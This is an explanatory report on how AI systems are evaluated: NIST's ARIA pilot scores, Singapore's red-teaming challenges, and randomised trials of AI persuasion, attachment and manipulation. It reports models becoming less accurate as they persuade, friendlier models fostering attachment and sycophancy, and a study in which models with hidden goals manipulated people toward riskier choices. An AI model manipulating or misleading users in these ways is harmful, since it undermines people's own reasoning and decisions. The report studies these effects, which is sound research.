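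Real users also word their questions differently, as the logs of health conversations showed. The Princeton researchers found that agents often handled technical faults, such as an unresponsive service, but could fail when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. Evaluators can partly automate the check for this weakness by testing several wordings of each question. It is harder to imitate a claimant who misunderstands the first answer and bases her next question on the mistake.

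Finally, the deployer may change the system. A welfare agency might add its own instructions, connect the chatbot to its rulebook and filter some answers, and any of these changes could make it safer or less safe than the model the institute tested. The way a test combines instructions can also affect the results. In the second joint exercise, the jailbreak test put the system's instructions and the user's message into a single prompt, whereas products often keep them separate. Vij and colleagues acknowledge that this made it less clear which instructions the model should follow, so the weak jailbreak results may not carry over to products that use the same models.

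In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, the network's members agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems, but said the field had not settled on how best to do it. Singapore's institute has since published advice on the subject, which UK AISI summarises. The advice covers building realistic test environments and combining fixed rules, judge models and human reviewers.

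A bad test result usually requires fewer assumptions to interpret than a good one. If a model gives a user working instructions for fraud in a test, it can do so at least under those conditions, and the developer has a problem to fix. If the model refuses 100 such requests, it may still comply with the next one.

### How much weight to put on benchmarks

Critics of benchmarks disagree about the remedy. The Princeton researchers want better automated tests, with repeated runs, reworded requests and reports of the most serious failures. The National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations told NIST that high-stakes uses also need human review, red teaming, field testing and monitoring after release. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* that fixed benchmarks often have weak validity, but that separate audits of individual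 systems rarely work at scale.

Defenders of automated tests can point to the time and cost of the alternatives. The German trial of medical advice involved 600 people, and its results came out the year after they took part. A trial of that size in each of the ten languages of the second joint exercise would need 6,000 people, and evaluators would have to repeat it for the next model. An institute with a few weeks before a release can't do this, but it can run a benchmark in every language for which it has good translations and reviewers.

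That is a good reason to run automated tests first, but not to rely on them alone. Evaluators don't have to repeat every study of people for every model. An agency could combine findings like those from the Los Angeles caseworkers with a new model's error rate, but it would need a new study if that model's mistakes were more persuasive or harder to spot. France's institute similarly recommends asking what decision the results will inform and starting with light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile.

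The network's own guidance doesn't yet help with those deeper tests. It excludes red teaming, tests of agents, expert assessments, uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), a summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The guidance also doesn't cover how to build a new test.

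The network's guidance covers only automated tests, but this is weak evidence that the institutes care only about what models can do. The network says it started with these tests because new evaluators will probably run them first and because it could build on the American draft. It recommends combining them with other methods and says it may cover those in future. Its members also do work that the guidance leaves out. AISI has run large trials with people, and NIST has drafted guidance on uplift studies.

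The network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents, according to the AI Security Institute, and evaluators can also test agents without users. Shared instructions for testing a model alone are already available, but an organisation that wants to test a benefits chatbot with real claimants may have to wait for instructions from the institutes. That could push new evaluators further towards automated tests, even if the network doesn't intend it.

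## Red teaming and field testing: the NIST pilot

The international network's guidance doesn't yet cover tests that involve people, but NIST has tried combining such tests with automated ones. In its pilot, ARIA 0.1 (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), NIST tested chatbots with scripted prompts, red teaming and field testing, then combined the results into risk scores. The pilot was small, and the scores are too uncertain to rank the chatbots. But NIST published enough detail for outsiders to recalculate the scores, so the pilot is a good example of how such an evaluation works and where it can go wrong.

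NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which has evaluated technologies for decades, designed the pilot separately from the US AI Safety Institute. The results would inform the institute's work over time, according to a 2024 article from AFCEA, a professional association for defence communications. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. ARIA is not a certification programme, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, and the rules barred participants from advertising that they had taken part.

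### Three scenarios and three levels of testing

NIST didn't want members of the public trying to extract instructions for weapons, so it used harmless tasks as stand-ins for more serious risks. *Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) sets out three scenarios.

| Scenario | The chatbot's task | The risk it stands in for | Example of a failure |
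|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without revealing anything after a chosen episode | Easier access to dangerous information, such as information about biological materials | Revealing a later plot twist |
| Meal Planner | Suggest meals that suit the user's diet, allergies and tastes | Worse performance for some groups of people | Recommending a food the user is allergic to |
| Pathfinder | Plan a trip using real places, dates and distances | False information that the chatbot states confidently | Inventing a landmark |

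Every application had to go through all three levels of testing. The first, model testing, used a short automated script of three prompts for TV Spoilers, five for Pathfinder and eight for Meal Planner. All eight meal prompts were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with variations such as a nut allergy, coeliac disease or a $50 budget.

At the second level, red teamers tried to make the chatbots break their rules. NIST told them to look for weaknesses and gave examples, such as getting the travel chatbot to suggest driving from San Diego to Honolulu. At the third level, field testers used the chatbots for ordinary purposes. They first had a "free play" conversation on any topic. Then they planned a meal or a trip, or asked about a TV series, and stopped when they felt they had the information they needed. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes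 scores based on 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

Red teaming and field testing measure different things. If red teamers get the benefits chatbot to reveal another claimant's address in 10 of 50 attempts, the agency learns that the chatbot can leak addresses and which requests make it do so. The agency can't conclude that one conversation in five leaks an address, because ordinary claimants rarely ask for a stranger's.

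A field test can estimate how often leaks happen in ordinary use, but a small one can easily miss them. If 19 testers have one conversation each and none sees a leak, the agency can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 15%. With 200,000 consultations a year, even a 1% rate would mean 2,000 leaks. The agency therefore needs red teaming to find rare failures and a large field test to measure how often more common ones occur.

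### Judging 508 conversations

Seven annotators then judged which conversations had gone wrong, making 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues (NIST, 2025). The most important question was whether the chatbot had violated a guardrail, a rule about what it should and shouldn't share. Releasing prohibited content and withholding permitted content both counted as violations, so a TV chatbot that refused to discuss any episode would fail.

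*The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters et al., 2024) describes how the annotators were supposed to work. They trained on the scenarios, passed a quality test and received reference material, such as the plots of the TV series. NIST didn't tell them whether a dialogue came from a script, a red teamer or a field tester, though they could often guess. They had to judge only what was in the dialogue, without speculating about the user's intentions.

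More than one annotator judged each dialogue. In a step called calibration, they discussed difficult cases and tried to reach a consensus. If they couldn't agree, the plan was to record the different answers instead of taking a majority vote. NIST's counts for the guardrail question differed greatly before and after calibration.

| Answer | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 185 | 49 |
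| No violation | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | None listed |
| No answer, because of the reply to an earlier question | 223 | None listed |
| Total | 964 | 267 |

Among the yes-or-no answers, the share of violations fell from 29% to 18%. The first set has 964 judgements on 508 dialogues, or almost two per dialogue. The second has only 267 judgements, so it covers at most 267 of the dialogues, just over half. Because of this difference, the fall does not establish that more than a third of the apparent violations were mistakes.

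Calibration could have caused the whole fall. For example, two annotators labeling the same 100 dialogues might both see a violation in 10, disagree about 40, and both see none in 50. That makes 60 yes answers out of 200, or 30%. If they then discuss the 40 disputed dialogues and agree that 10 contain violations, the final count is 20 dialogues out of 100, or 20%.

But the share could also have fallen without anyone changing their mind, if the calibrated set happened to include fewer dialogues with violations. To separate these explanations, NIST would need to compare answers about the same dialogues before and after calibration.

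Each set is still useful by itself. The first shows that annotators who reached the question could not decide 15% of the time, so the question was hard to answer. The second gives the rate of violations within the calibrated set. Neither shows how often ordinary users would encounter a violation, because the dialogues include scripted prompts and deliberate attacks.

The testers also filled in questionnaires. Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort they had needed. Field testers rated qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and said whether they trusted the chatbot. NIST also asked how likely they were to cook the meal, watch the series or take the trip. That question is the closest to the reliance step in the benefits chatbot's harm chain, because bad advice of this kind causes harm only if someone acts on it.

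### Recalculating one score

NIST combined the annotations and questionnaires into the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. In the pilot, the index covered only an application's "validity and reliability", roughly whether it did what its intended use required. This differs from test validity, which concerns the conclusions evaluators draw from a test.

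NIST published scores for three examples. Application C was a meal planner that used an openly available model with additional training. Readers can recalculate its score from the published figures for each question.

| Part of the index | Published scores | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing, annotators | 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24, 5.95 | Mean | **6.30** |
| Red teaming, annotators | 3.15, 3.05, 4.24, 3.35, 3.26, 4.88, 3.27, 4.69 | Mean | 3.74 |
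| Red teaming, testers | 1.89, 4.20 | Mean | 3.05 |
| Red teaming, combined | 3.74, 3.05 | Mean | **3.39** |
| Field testing, annotators | 1.88, 2.92, 2.50, 5.12, 1.79, 3.32, 7.42 | Mean | 3.56 |
| Field testing, testers | 1.67, 2.03, 3.59, 1.67, 3.33 | Median | 2.03 |
| Field testing, combined | 3.56, 2.03 | Mean | **2.80** |
| Overall | 6.30, 3.39, 2.80 | Maximum | **6.30** |

This matches the method that Greenberg and colleagues describe, although they say the median applies to "field testing only", which could include the field-test annotators. The published result for those annotators is 3.56, which is the mean of their seven scores; the median is 2.92. NIST therefore used the median only for the testers' own answers.

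That choice can change an overall score even when the application and the testers' answers stay the same. Schwartz and colleagues used a mean at this step in the design document's example. For Application B, the TV chatbot, switching to the mean would cut the field-testing score from 4.29 to 3.46. Red teaming would then have the highest score, and the overall score would fall from 4.29 to 3.55. For Application C, the switch would raise the field-testing score from 2.80 to 3.01 and leave the overall score at 6.30.

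### What the maximum hides

Application C's overall score, 6.30, is its model-testing score. Any field-testing score from 0 to 6.30 would have produced the same result. Someone who sees only the overall score wouldn't know that the people who planned meals with the chatbot were fairly satisfied.

Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap. The field testers may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the chatbot may handle isolated scripted prompts badly, or the script may not resemble what people really ask. The developer would need to fix the chatbot in the first case, and NIST would need to fix the script in the third. The gap may also be partly due to chance, since the high scores in model testing came from small samples.

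Schwartz and colleagues wanted to stop strengths in one area from hiding weaknesses in another, which is a good reason to use the maximum anyway. If NIST had averaged the three levels, Application C would have scored 4.16, and good behaviour with ordinary users could have offset failures under attack. An agency responsible for people with severe allergies would probably prefer to see the worst result.

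However, taking the maximum also tends to pick out results that are high by chance. Suppose a chatbot's true risk is 4 at all three levels, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three measurements would average about 4.8. The problem is worse when one level has much less data than the others, because its score can be far too high by chance.

The means at the lower steps still let strengths hide weaknesses. In model testing, the travel chatbot, Application A, scored 3.00 for guardrail violations and close to zero on everything else, so its score for that level was only 0.72. A chatbot that scored 10 for guardrail violations in red teaming and 0 on the other seven questions would have an annotator score of 1.25, which looks very safe.

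This happens because the index gives a forbidden disclosure the same weight as unnatural dialogue. NIST says it plans to explore weighting, which would help. For a serious harm, though, it would be simpler to report the violations separately and set a limit on them that no other score can offset.

### How much the scores can bear

The published scores have no margins of error, which is the main reason Greenberg and colleagues advise against using them to rank models. The three examples also involve different tasks, so Application C's higher score doesn't show that it is a worse chatbot than Application A.

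Some of the scores are suspiciously similar, given that the three applications were different chatbots discussing different topics (travel, television and food). For low-value information, they scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing, and all three scored 4.69 in red teaming. This could be a coincidence or a result of how NIST processed the data, but until somebody explains it, these scores are weak evidence about any one application.

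These scores may also make the chatbots look worse than they were. Under the 2024 design, annotators judged content quality only in dialogues where they had already found a guardrail violation. The pilot's numbers are consistent with this design, with 65 annotations of content quality compared with 964 of risk. If NIST followed the design, the 7.42 describes only dialogues with violations, but the index uses it as a result for field testing in general. Leaving out the two content scores would reduce the field annotators' result for Application C from 3.56 to 2.84.

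The questionnaire scores need care too. Field testers rated qualities such as helpfulness from 1 to 7, and most of the published results fit a simple conversion:

*risk score = (7 − rating) ÷ 6 × 10*

Application B received a rating of 4, the middle of the scale, for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, which converts to a risk score of 5.00 for each. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that its high user score may reflect dissatisfaction or problems that users detected, but the testers may instead have been indifferent. The difference matters because their answers raised the overall score.

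The index includes the number of attacks that red teamers said had succeeded but doesn't list the number they tried. Two successes in two attempts suggest a much weaker chatbot than two successes in 40. Unless NIST adjusted for this, persistent red teamers could make a chatbot look riskier than less persistent ones would.

Finally, NIST decided which questions counted towards validity and reliability only after the testing had finished. Each choice may have been reasonable, but evaluators who already have the data can influence the result through such choices, even unintentionally. NIST plans to decide this while designing the questions in future, and to work on measuring uncertainty.

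### Can spoilers stand in for dangerous information?

The case for stand-ins is that they make a difficult test practical. Anyone can try to extract a plot twist, and an annotator with an episode guide can tell whether they succeeded. Testing for information about biological weapons would require secure storage for the answers and specialists to judge them. NIST has used stand-ins successfully before. Since 1996, its speaker recognition evaluations have used recorded telephone conversations instead of testing the technology in banks or call centres.

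Recognising a voice over the telephone is much the same task in a bank as in a test, but withholding a spoiler may have little in common with withholding weapons information. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, whereas the participating teams had to add a rule about spoilers for the pilot. If a model revealed spoilers, that might therefore reflect the team's instructions more than the model's built-in safeguards.

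The information also differs. A plot twist can be given away in one sentence, but making a weapon takes many steps, and an answer that omits or garbles one of them may be useless. An attacker may also need several attempts and enough knowledge to recognise a wrong answer. A chatbot could therefore leak spoilers easily without giving anyone much help with a weapon.

Spoilers are probably a better stand-in for private information, because in both cases the chatbot has to determine what each person is allowed to see. Whether a plot detail is forbidden depends on how far the viewer has watched, just as a claimant's address can be shown to her but not to a stranger. The pilot's instructions to red teamers mention private and proprietary information as well as dangerous information.

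The other two scenarios depend less on analogy, because a recipe with nuts in it is a real danger to someone with a nut allergy and a false train time is a real mistake. But a chatbot's treatment of vegetarians is much weaker evidence of how it treats ethnic minorities or people who speak other languages, especially since the pilot took place only in English.

The 2024 design document acknowledges that each series of evaluations would have to establish whether the scenarios were good stand-ins. Evaluators could, for example, test the same models on spoilers and, in a secure setting, on dangerous requests. If the models that leaked the most spoilers also gave the most help with dangerous requests, evaluators could put more trust in the spoiler test. Seven applications are too few for a convincing comparison, and most of them may not have attempted the same task.

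### Do testers behave like users?

NIST's field testers held conversations with the chatbots and could ask about their own diets and favourite series, whereas participants in the German medical trial read stored answers. This makes the testers' behaviour more realistic, but their tasks were still hypothetical. The instructions began with the word "suppose", and testers did not have to cook the meal or pay for the trip.

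People who have nothing at stake may check the answers less carefully. They may also have no chance to notice an error, since a tester fills in the questionnaire without making the trip on which a traveller would find that a museum had closed. In Application C's field test, annotators gave out-of-date information a risk score of 5.12, while testers gave inaccuracy a score of 2.03. The questions differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap is what one would expect if testers missed some of the errors.

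The opposite is also possible, because testers who know they are taking part in an AI evaluation may look for mistakes they would normally ignore. NIST's testing interface also hid which application people were using. This made the test fairer to the developers, but in ordinary life people may trust a chatbot more because they recognise the company behind it.

If red teamers fail, this shows only that people with their skills and time failed. A recruited red teamer has a set task and a limited session, while an employee of a rival company or an angry former partner may spend weeks trying to get someone's personal information. In the pilot, NIST did at least ask how much effort a successful attack had taken.

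*Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning* (Briggs, Westling and Skeadas) presents red teaming and field testing as ways to test systems where organisations deploy them. The benefits agency could do this more easily than NIST. It could offer the chatbot to a few hundred claimants who already have questions, have staff check every answer before anyone acts on it, and contact the claimants a month later. The checks would slow the service down and might change how people use it, but the claimants would have a real reason to care whether the answers were right.

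### The 2026 planning manual

On 18 September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, by Theodore Jensen and colleagues. According to NIST's online catalogue, it outlines the components of an evaluation that uses the ARIA approach. It is meant to help with planning further evaluations like the pilot, whose report recorded what NIST did with seven applications. The manual complements NIST's broader TEVV-Athlon draft, published six weeks earlier.

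A manual makes the method easier to copy, but evidence is still missing that revealing spoilers predicts more serious leaks, or that the index ranks chatbots correctly. An organisation that follows the ARIA approach would therefore be better off adopting the three levels of testing before the index.

For the benefits agency, this would mean writing a script of typical questions, asking red teamers to try to extract other people's data, and letting claimants use the chatbot for ordinary queries. It doesn't need a stand-in, because it knows what the chatbot is for and can use invented claimants' records. Before testing, it should also decide which results count and how much each matters. If it wants a single score for its managers, it could publish the three separate results and the number of serious violations alongside that score.

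### Singapore's red-teaming challenge

Singapore, by contrast, tested directly for the harm it was worried about. In November and December 2024, its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a red-teaming challenge with Humane Intelligence, an AI auditing organisation. According to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), over 350 participants from nine countries tested four language models for stereotypes.

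The participants' knowledge was central to the design. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* explains that no single organisation can test across so many languages and cultures. A programmer in Singapore could translate a list of offensive statements into Hindi, but might not know which regional jokes or assumptions an Indian reader would find insulting. Automated tests in several languages, such as the network's joint exercises, rely on prompts written in advance, while red teamers can come up with new ones during the conversation.

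Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models* reports that the models gave racially and culturally offensive answers in English and eight Asian languages. The results came out in February 2025, about two months after the exercise, while NIST's report appeared roughly a year after its planned testing period. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* includes the instructions for red teamers and annotators, so other countries can reuse or criticise the method.

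For the second round, in January 2026, IMDA switched to testing whether generative AI applications leak data (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2026). Observers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science attended.

| | NIST pilot | Singapore, 2024 | Singapore, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Stand-ins for several risks | Stereotypes | Data leaks |
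| Systems | Seven applications | Four language models | Generative AI applications |
| People | 51 red teamers and 19 field testers behind the pilot index | Over 350 participants | Over 80 participants |
| Participants' countries | Not a focus of the design | 9 | 14 |
| Languages | English | English and eight Asian languages | English and regional languages |

The Singapore exercises avoid the problem of stand-ins, because an offensive answer is itself an example of the harm. They also show the value of recruiting people for what they know. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports from the second round that what works in English doesn't always work in regional languages, which an English-only test like NIST's could not have found.

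But like other red teaming, the challenge can't show how often ordinary users receive offensive answers, or how those answers affect them. Annotators may also disagree for good reasons, since a remark about caste or religion can be harmless in one country and insulting in another. If the evaluators insist on a consensus, the final label may reflect the views of whoever is most persuasive. NIST's plan to keep unresolved disagreements on record would suit this kind of test particularly well.

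A government with Singapore's concerns could add a field test in which people in each country use the models for everyday tasks in their own language. Red teamers could first identify the stereotypes to look for, and local annotators could then count how often these appeared without anyone trying to elicit them.

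## Experiments on how AI changes beliefs and habits

To find out how an AI system affects people's beliefs, evaluators have to let some people talk to it and compare them with others who don't. Annotators can judge whether a chatbot's answer is one-sided, but they can't tell whether it will change anyone's mind, because people can react differently to the same argument. An argument for a higher fuel tax might persuade a cyclist but annoy a lorry driver.

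AISI's Human Influence team runs randomised controlled trials to study how AI changes people's beliefs and habits. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen, who works on the team, defines influence as an AI system convincing someone to do, believe or feel something they otherwise wouldn't have. Gausen says influence depends on the user, the length of the interaction and the context. Automated tests with simulated users can detect persuasive arguments in a model's replies, but Gausen considers trials the gold standard for measuring how those arguments affect people.

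### The basic estimate

The difficult word in Gausen's definition is "otherwise", because nobody can observe what the same person would have believed without the conversation. A trial estimates this from a control group:

*effect of the AI = mean outcome in the AI group − mean outcome in the control group*

Suppose people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Those who talk to the AI move from 48 to 60 on average, while the control group moves from 48 to 50. The effect is 10 points, not 12, because people would have moved about two points anyway, perhaps from thinking harder when they saw the question again.

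Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, even in ways nobody measured, such as stubbornness. They stay comparable only if people don't drop out of one group more than the other.

Even in a randomised experiment, the participants may differ from the public, and their conversations may differ from ordinary use. Randomisation also doesn't show how the effect varies between people. An average change of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that a fifth of people moved by 50 and the rest didn't move.

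### The persuasion study in *Science*

The team's largest published trial, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), tested 19 language models on 76,977 participants and 707 political issues. According to the preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political position before and after exchanging two to ten rounds of messages with a model instructed to persuade them. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two rounds without losing their fee, but they stayed for seven rounds and nine minutes on average.

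The three experiments produced more than 91,000 persuasive conversations. Among the leading models of the time, the effect ranged from 8.6 points for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 11.8 points for the March 2025 version, with GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 in between. These figures are movements on the 100-point scale, not percentages of people who changed sides.

The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to find out what makes AI persuasive.

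| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 with GPT-4o, 3.6 with GPT-4.5 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training, across all models | 1.6 |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion | 2.3 for open models, 0.6 for developers' own models |
| Training the model to copy persuasive conversations | 0.3 (may be zero) |
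| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |

Model size mattered, but less than post-training, which is the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, yet they differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. The researchers' trend predicts a gain of 3.2 points from a hundred times as much computing power.

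Post-training can also make small models persuasive. A small Llama model had an effect of about 6 points by itself. When it wrote at least 12 possible replies at each step and a second model picked the most persuasive one, the effect rose to about 9 points, the same as the older GPT-4o's. Training the Llama model took less than a tenth of the computing power at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so an institute that tests only the largest models could miss persuasive ones.

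No method of personalisation added more than one point, which is surprisingly little given how much people worry about AI tailoring its arguments to each voter. However, the models received only participants' questionnaire answers, such as their age, their politics and the reasons for their opinion. The study therefore provides little evidence about a chatbot that someone has used for a year.

The most successful instruction was to use facts and evidence. It had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction just to be persuasive, and it also outperformed instructions to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The evidence that these claims caused the increase is weaker than the evidence for the instruction's effect, because the researchers randomly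 assigned the instructions but not the number of claims.

A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested the explanation more directly. AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A company could therefore change how persuasive its chatbot is by changing the length of its replies, and the results of a trial of one version may not apply to another.

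### Persuasion and accuracy

The *Science* study also found that what made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The researchers used AI to extract and check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% were accurate. But when they told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

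AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that models may run out of reliable facts as they try to include more of them. It doesn't show that false claims are more persuasive than true ones. When researchers told a model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to use facts. But this was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

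People may not notice the errors. In the follow-up with debaters, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. An evaluator who measures only persuasion could therefore give the best score to a model that misinforms people, and participants' honesty ratings wouldn't expose the misinformation.

### How long the effect lasts

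One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the *Science* study still showed between 36% and 42% of the original effect. In September 2026, researchers on the later study contacted people who had talked to an AI or a human persuader 5 to 10 months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

Most of the effect disappears within a year, but some of it can last for months after the study. That persistence makes it unlikely that participants were only telling researchers what they wanted to hear. Because the effect fades, AI's influence on public opinion could depend a lot on how often people have such conversations. These trials don't show whether later conversations add to the effect of the first or only restore what has faded.

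### Opinions and actions

Changing an answer on a 100-point opinion scale takes no effort, so the team also measured actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI could raise the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But they found no evidence that the AI's effects on attitudes were correlated with its effects on behaviour. An institute that wants to know whether AI can get people to sign, vote or pay should therefore measure that action, or something close to it.

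In a test within the study with debaters, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21p more than the control group, while those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7p more. About four and a half months later, participants had a new £1 to divide, and neither group gave detectably more than the control group.

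AI doesn't always have this effect on giving. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would donate to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed their decisions. The larger sum may have made people more careful, or discussing a decision may affect people differently from a fundraising appeal like the one in the Save the Children test, where the AI was instructed to raise money.

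### A month of daily conversations

Habits take longer to form than opinions, so the team used longer trials to study attachment to AI. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a Llama model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one session and answered further questions about a month later.

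The researchers made five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very friendly. The friendly versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in a relationship with the user. The researchers created these versions by adjusting the model's internal calculations instead of giving it written instructions, because users can persuade a model to ignore instructions. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics, and to use a model with or without a memory of earlier conversations.

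At first, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the friendly versions less engaging over time and the cold ones more so. Yet the friendlier versions increased attachment. Averaged over the month, people who used them scored 6 points higher on feeling sad that the week's conversations were over. They were also more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most of these outcomes.

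Attachment peaked with a moderately friendly version of the model, rather than the friendliest. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level of friendliness. A trial that compared only the least and most friendly versions would have missed this peak.

The friendlier versions had no detectable effect on depression and anxiety, or on loneliness and social contact, after a month. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary). The personal conversations may not have done harm, because the personal group ended up about the same as people who had only one session, while the politics group ended up better off. But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between the two trials,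 so other differences could explain this.

A test with one session would have missed most of these findings.

| Outcome | One session | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How much more engaging the friendlier versions were | 11 points in the first session | 4 points by the twentieth |
| Their effect on interest in future AI companionship | No detectable effect a month later | 5.8 points |
| Their effect on belief that AI is really conscious | No detectable effect a month later | 4.9 points |
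| Whether people chose to say goodbye to the AI at the end | Less often | 44% did so, with about twice the odds |

An evaluator who studied only one session would have concluded that people prefer friendly AI and that it does them no lasting harm. Developers face the same problem when they train models on users' reactions to single conversations. Kirk and colleagues think this may help explain why models have become friendlier and more sycophantic.

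The evidence for dependence is less certain. The researchers classified 23% of people as showing early signs of it, because they became sadder about ending the conversations while liking the AI less. For every 23 people who used a friendlier version instead of a colder one, about one more fitted this pattern. But the researchers measured sadness with a single question, and much of the increase came in the final week, when some sadness about losing access is normal and isn't evidence of addiction.

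Results also depend on what the AI is compared with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Everyone in Kirk and colleagues' trial used a chatbot, so its randomised comparisons show the effect of a chatbot's friendliness but not of having a chatbot at all.

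In AISI's trial of personal advice, most participants reported doing what GPT-4o suggested, but Luettgau and colleagues found that the advice didn't improve their wellbeing. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about both two weeks after the conversation, and 60% of participants said they had followed the advice even for serious problems and high-stakes recommendations. Asking people straight after the conversation how helpful it was would have missed these results, as well as any effects on other people involved. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic advice about relationships reduced people's intentions to act in ways that benefit others.

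### Other subjects and other countries

AISI's trials mostly involved people in Britain, and its persuasion studies mostly concerned politics. Google DeepMind tested whether such findings hold in other countries and on other topics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health. The experiments tested Gemini 3 Pro, and DeepMind had already published some of the results in that model's documentation. A developer can therefore include trials with thousands of people in its evaluation of a new model, though DeepMind was testing its own product.

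The study was designed to measure manipulation, which it defines as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group talked to a model with a hidden goal, such as getting the person to choose a riskier investment. Another talked to a model that had the same kind of goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The control group turned over cards with one-sided arguments. This is a tougher comparison than in the *Science* study, whose control group had no persuasive conversation, so the sizes of the effects aren't directly comparable.

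Participants then made choices that seemed to have real consequences. In the finance experiments, for example, they could stake a small bonus on the investment strategy they had chosen. In the health experiments, they could give up some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The investments and supplements were fictional, and the researchers explained this afterwards.

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. In one health comparison, people who talked to the model without manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen their original view than people who read the cards. This could be because the model was more cautious about health, and participants did find it more repetitive and less helpful on that subject. But the cards were also unusually persuasive in the health experiments, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other people,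 so the model's weak result may partly reflect a strong control condition.

Counting manipulative tactics would have predicted these effects poorly. In the public policy experiments, a second model flagged such tactics in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal. Yet the researchers detected no difference in effectiveness between the two versions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief. Using these tactics may still be wrong, but an automated count of them doesn't measure how much influence a model has.

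The results for countries are harder to interpret. In 22 of 24 comparisons, outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US. However, these tests compared how often people in each country changed their beliefs or took an action, without subtracting the rate in the control group. Suppose 20% of people in the UK and 40% in India donate after reading the cards, and 30% and 50% donate after talking to the AI. The two countries' rates differ by 20 percentage points, but the AI raises both by 10.

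The country tests show that an evaluator can't assume the rate of donations or changed beliefs in one country will hold in another. They are weaker evidence that AI manipulates Indians more or less than it manipulates Britons. An institute could test this by estimating the effect separately in each country and checking whether the effects differ.

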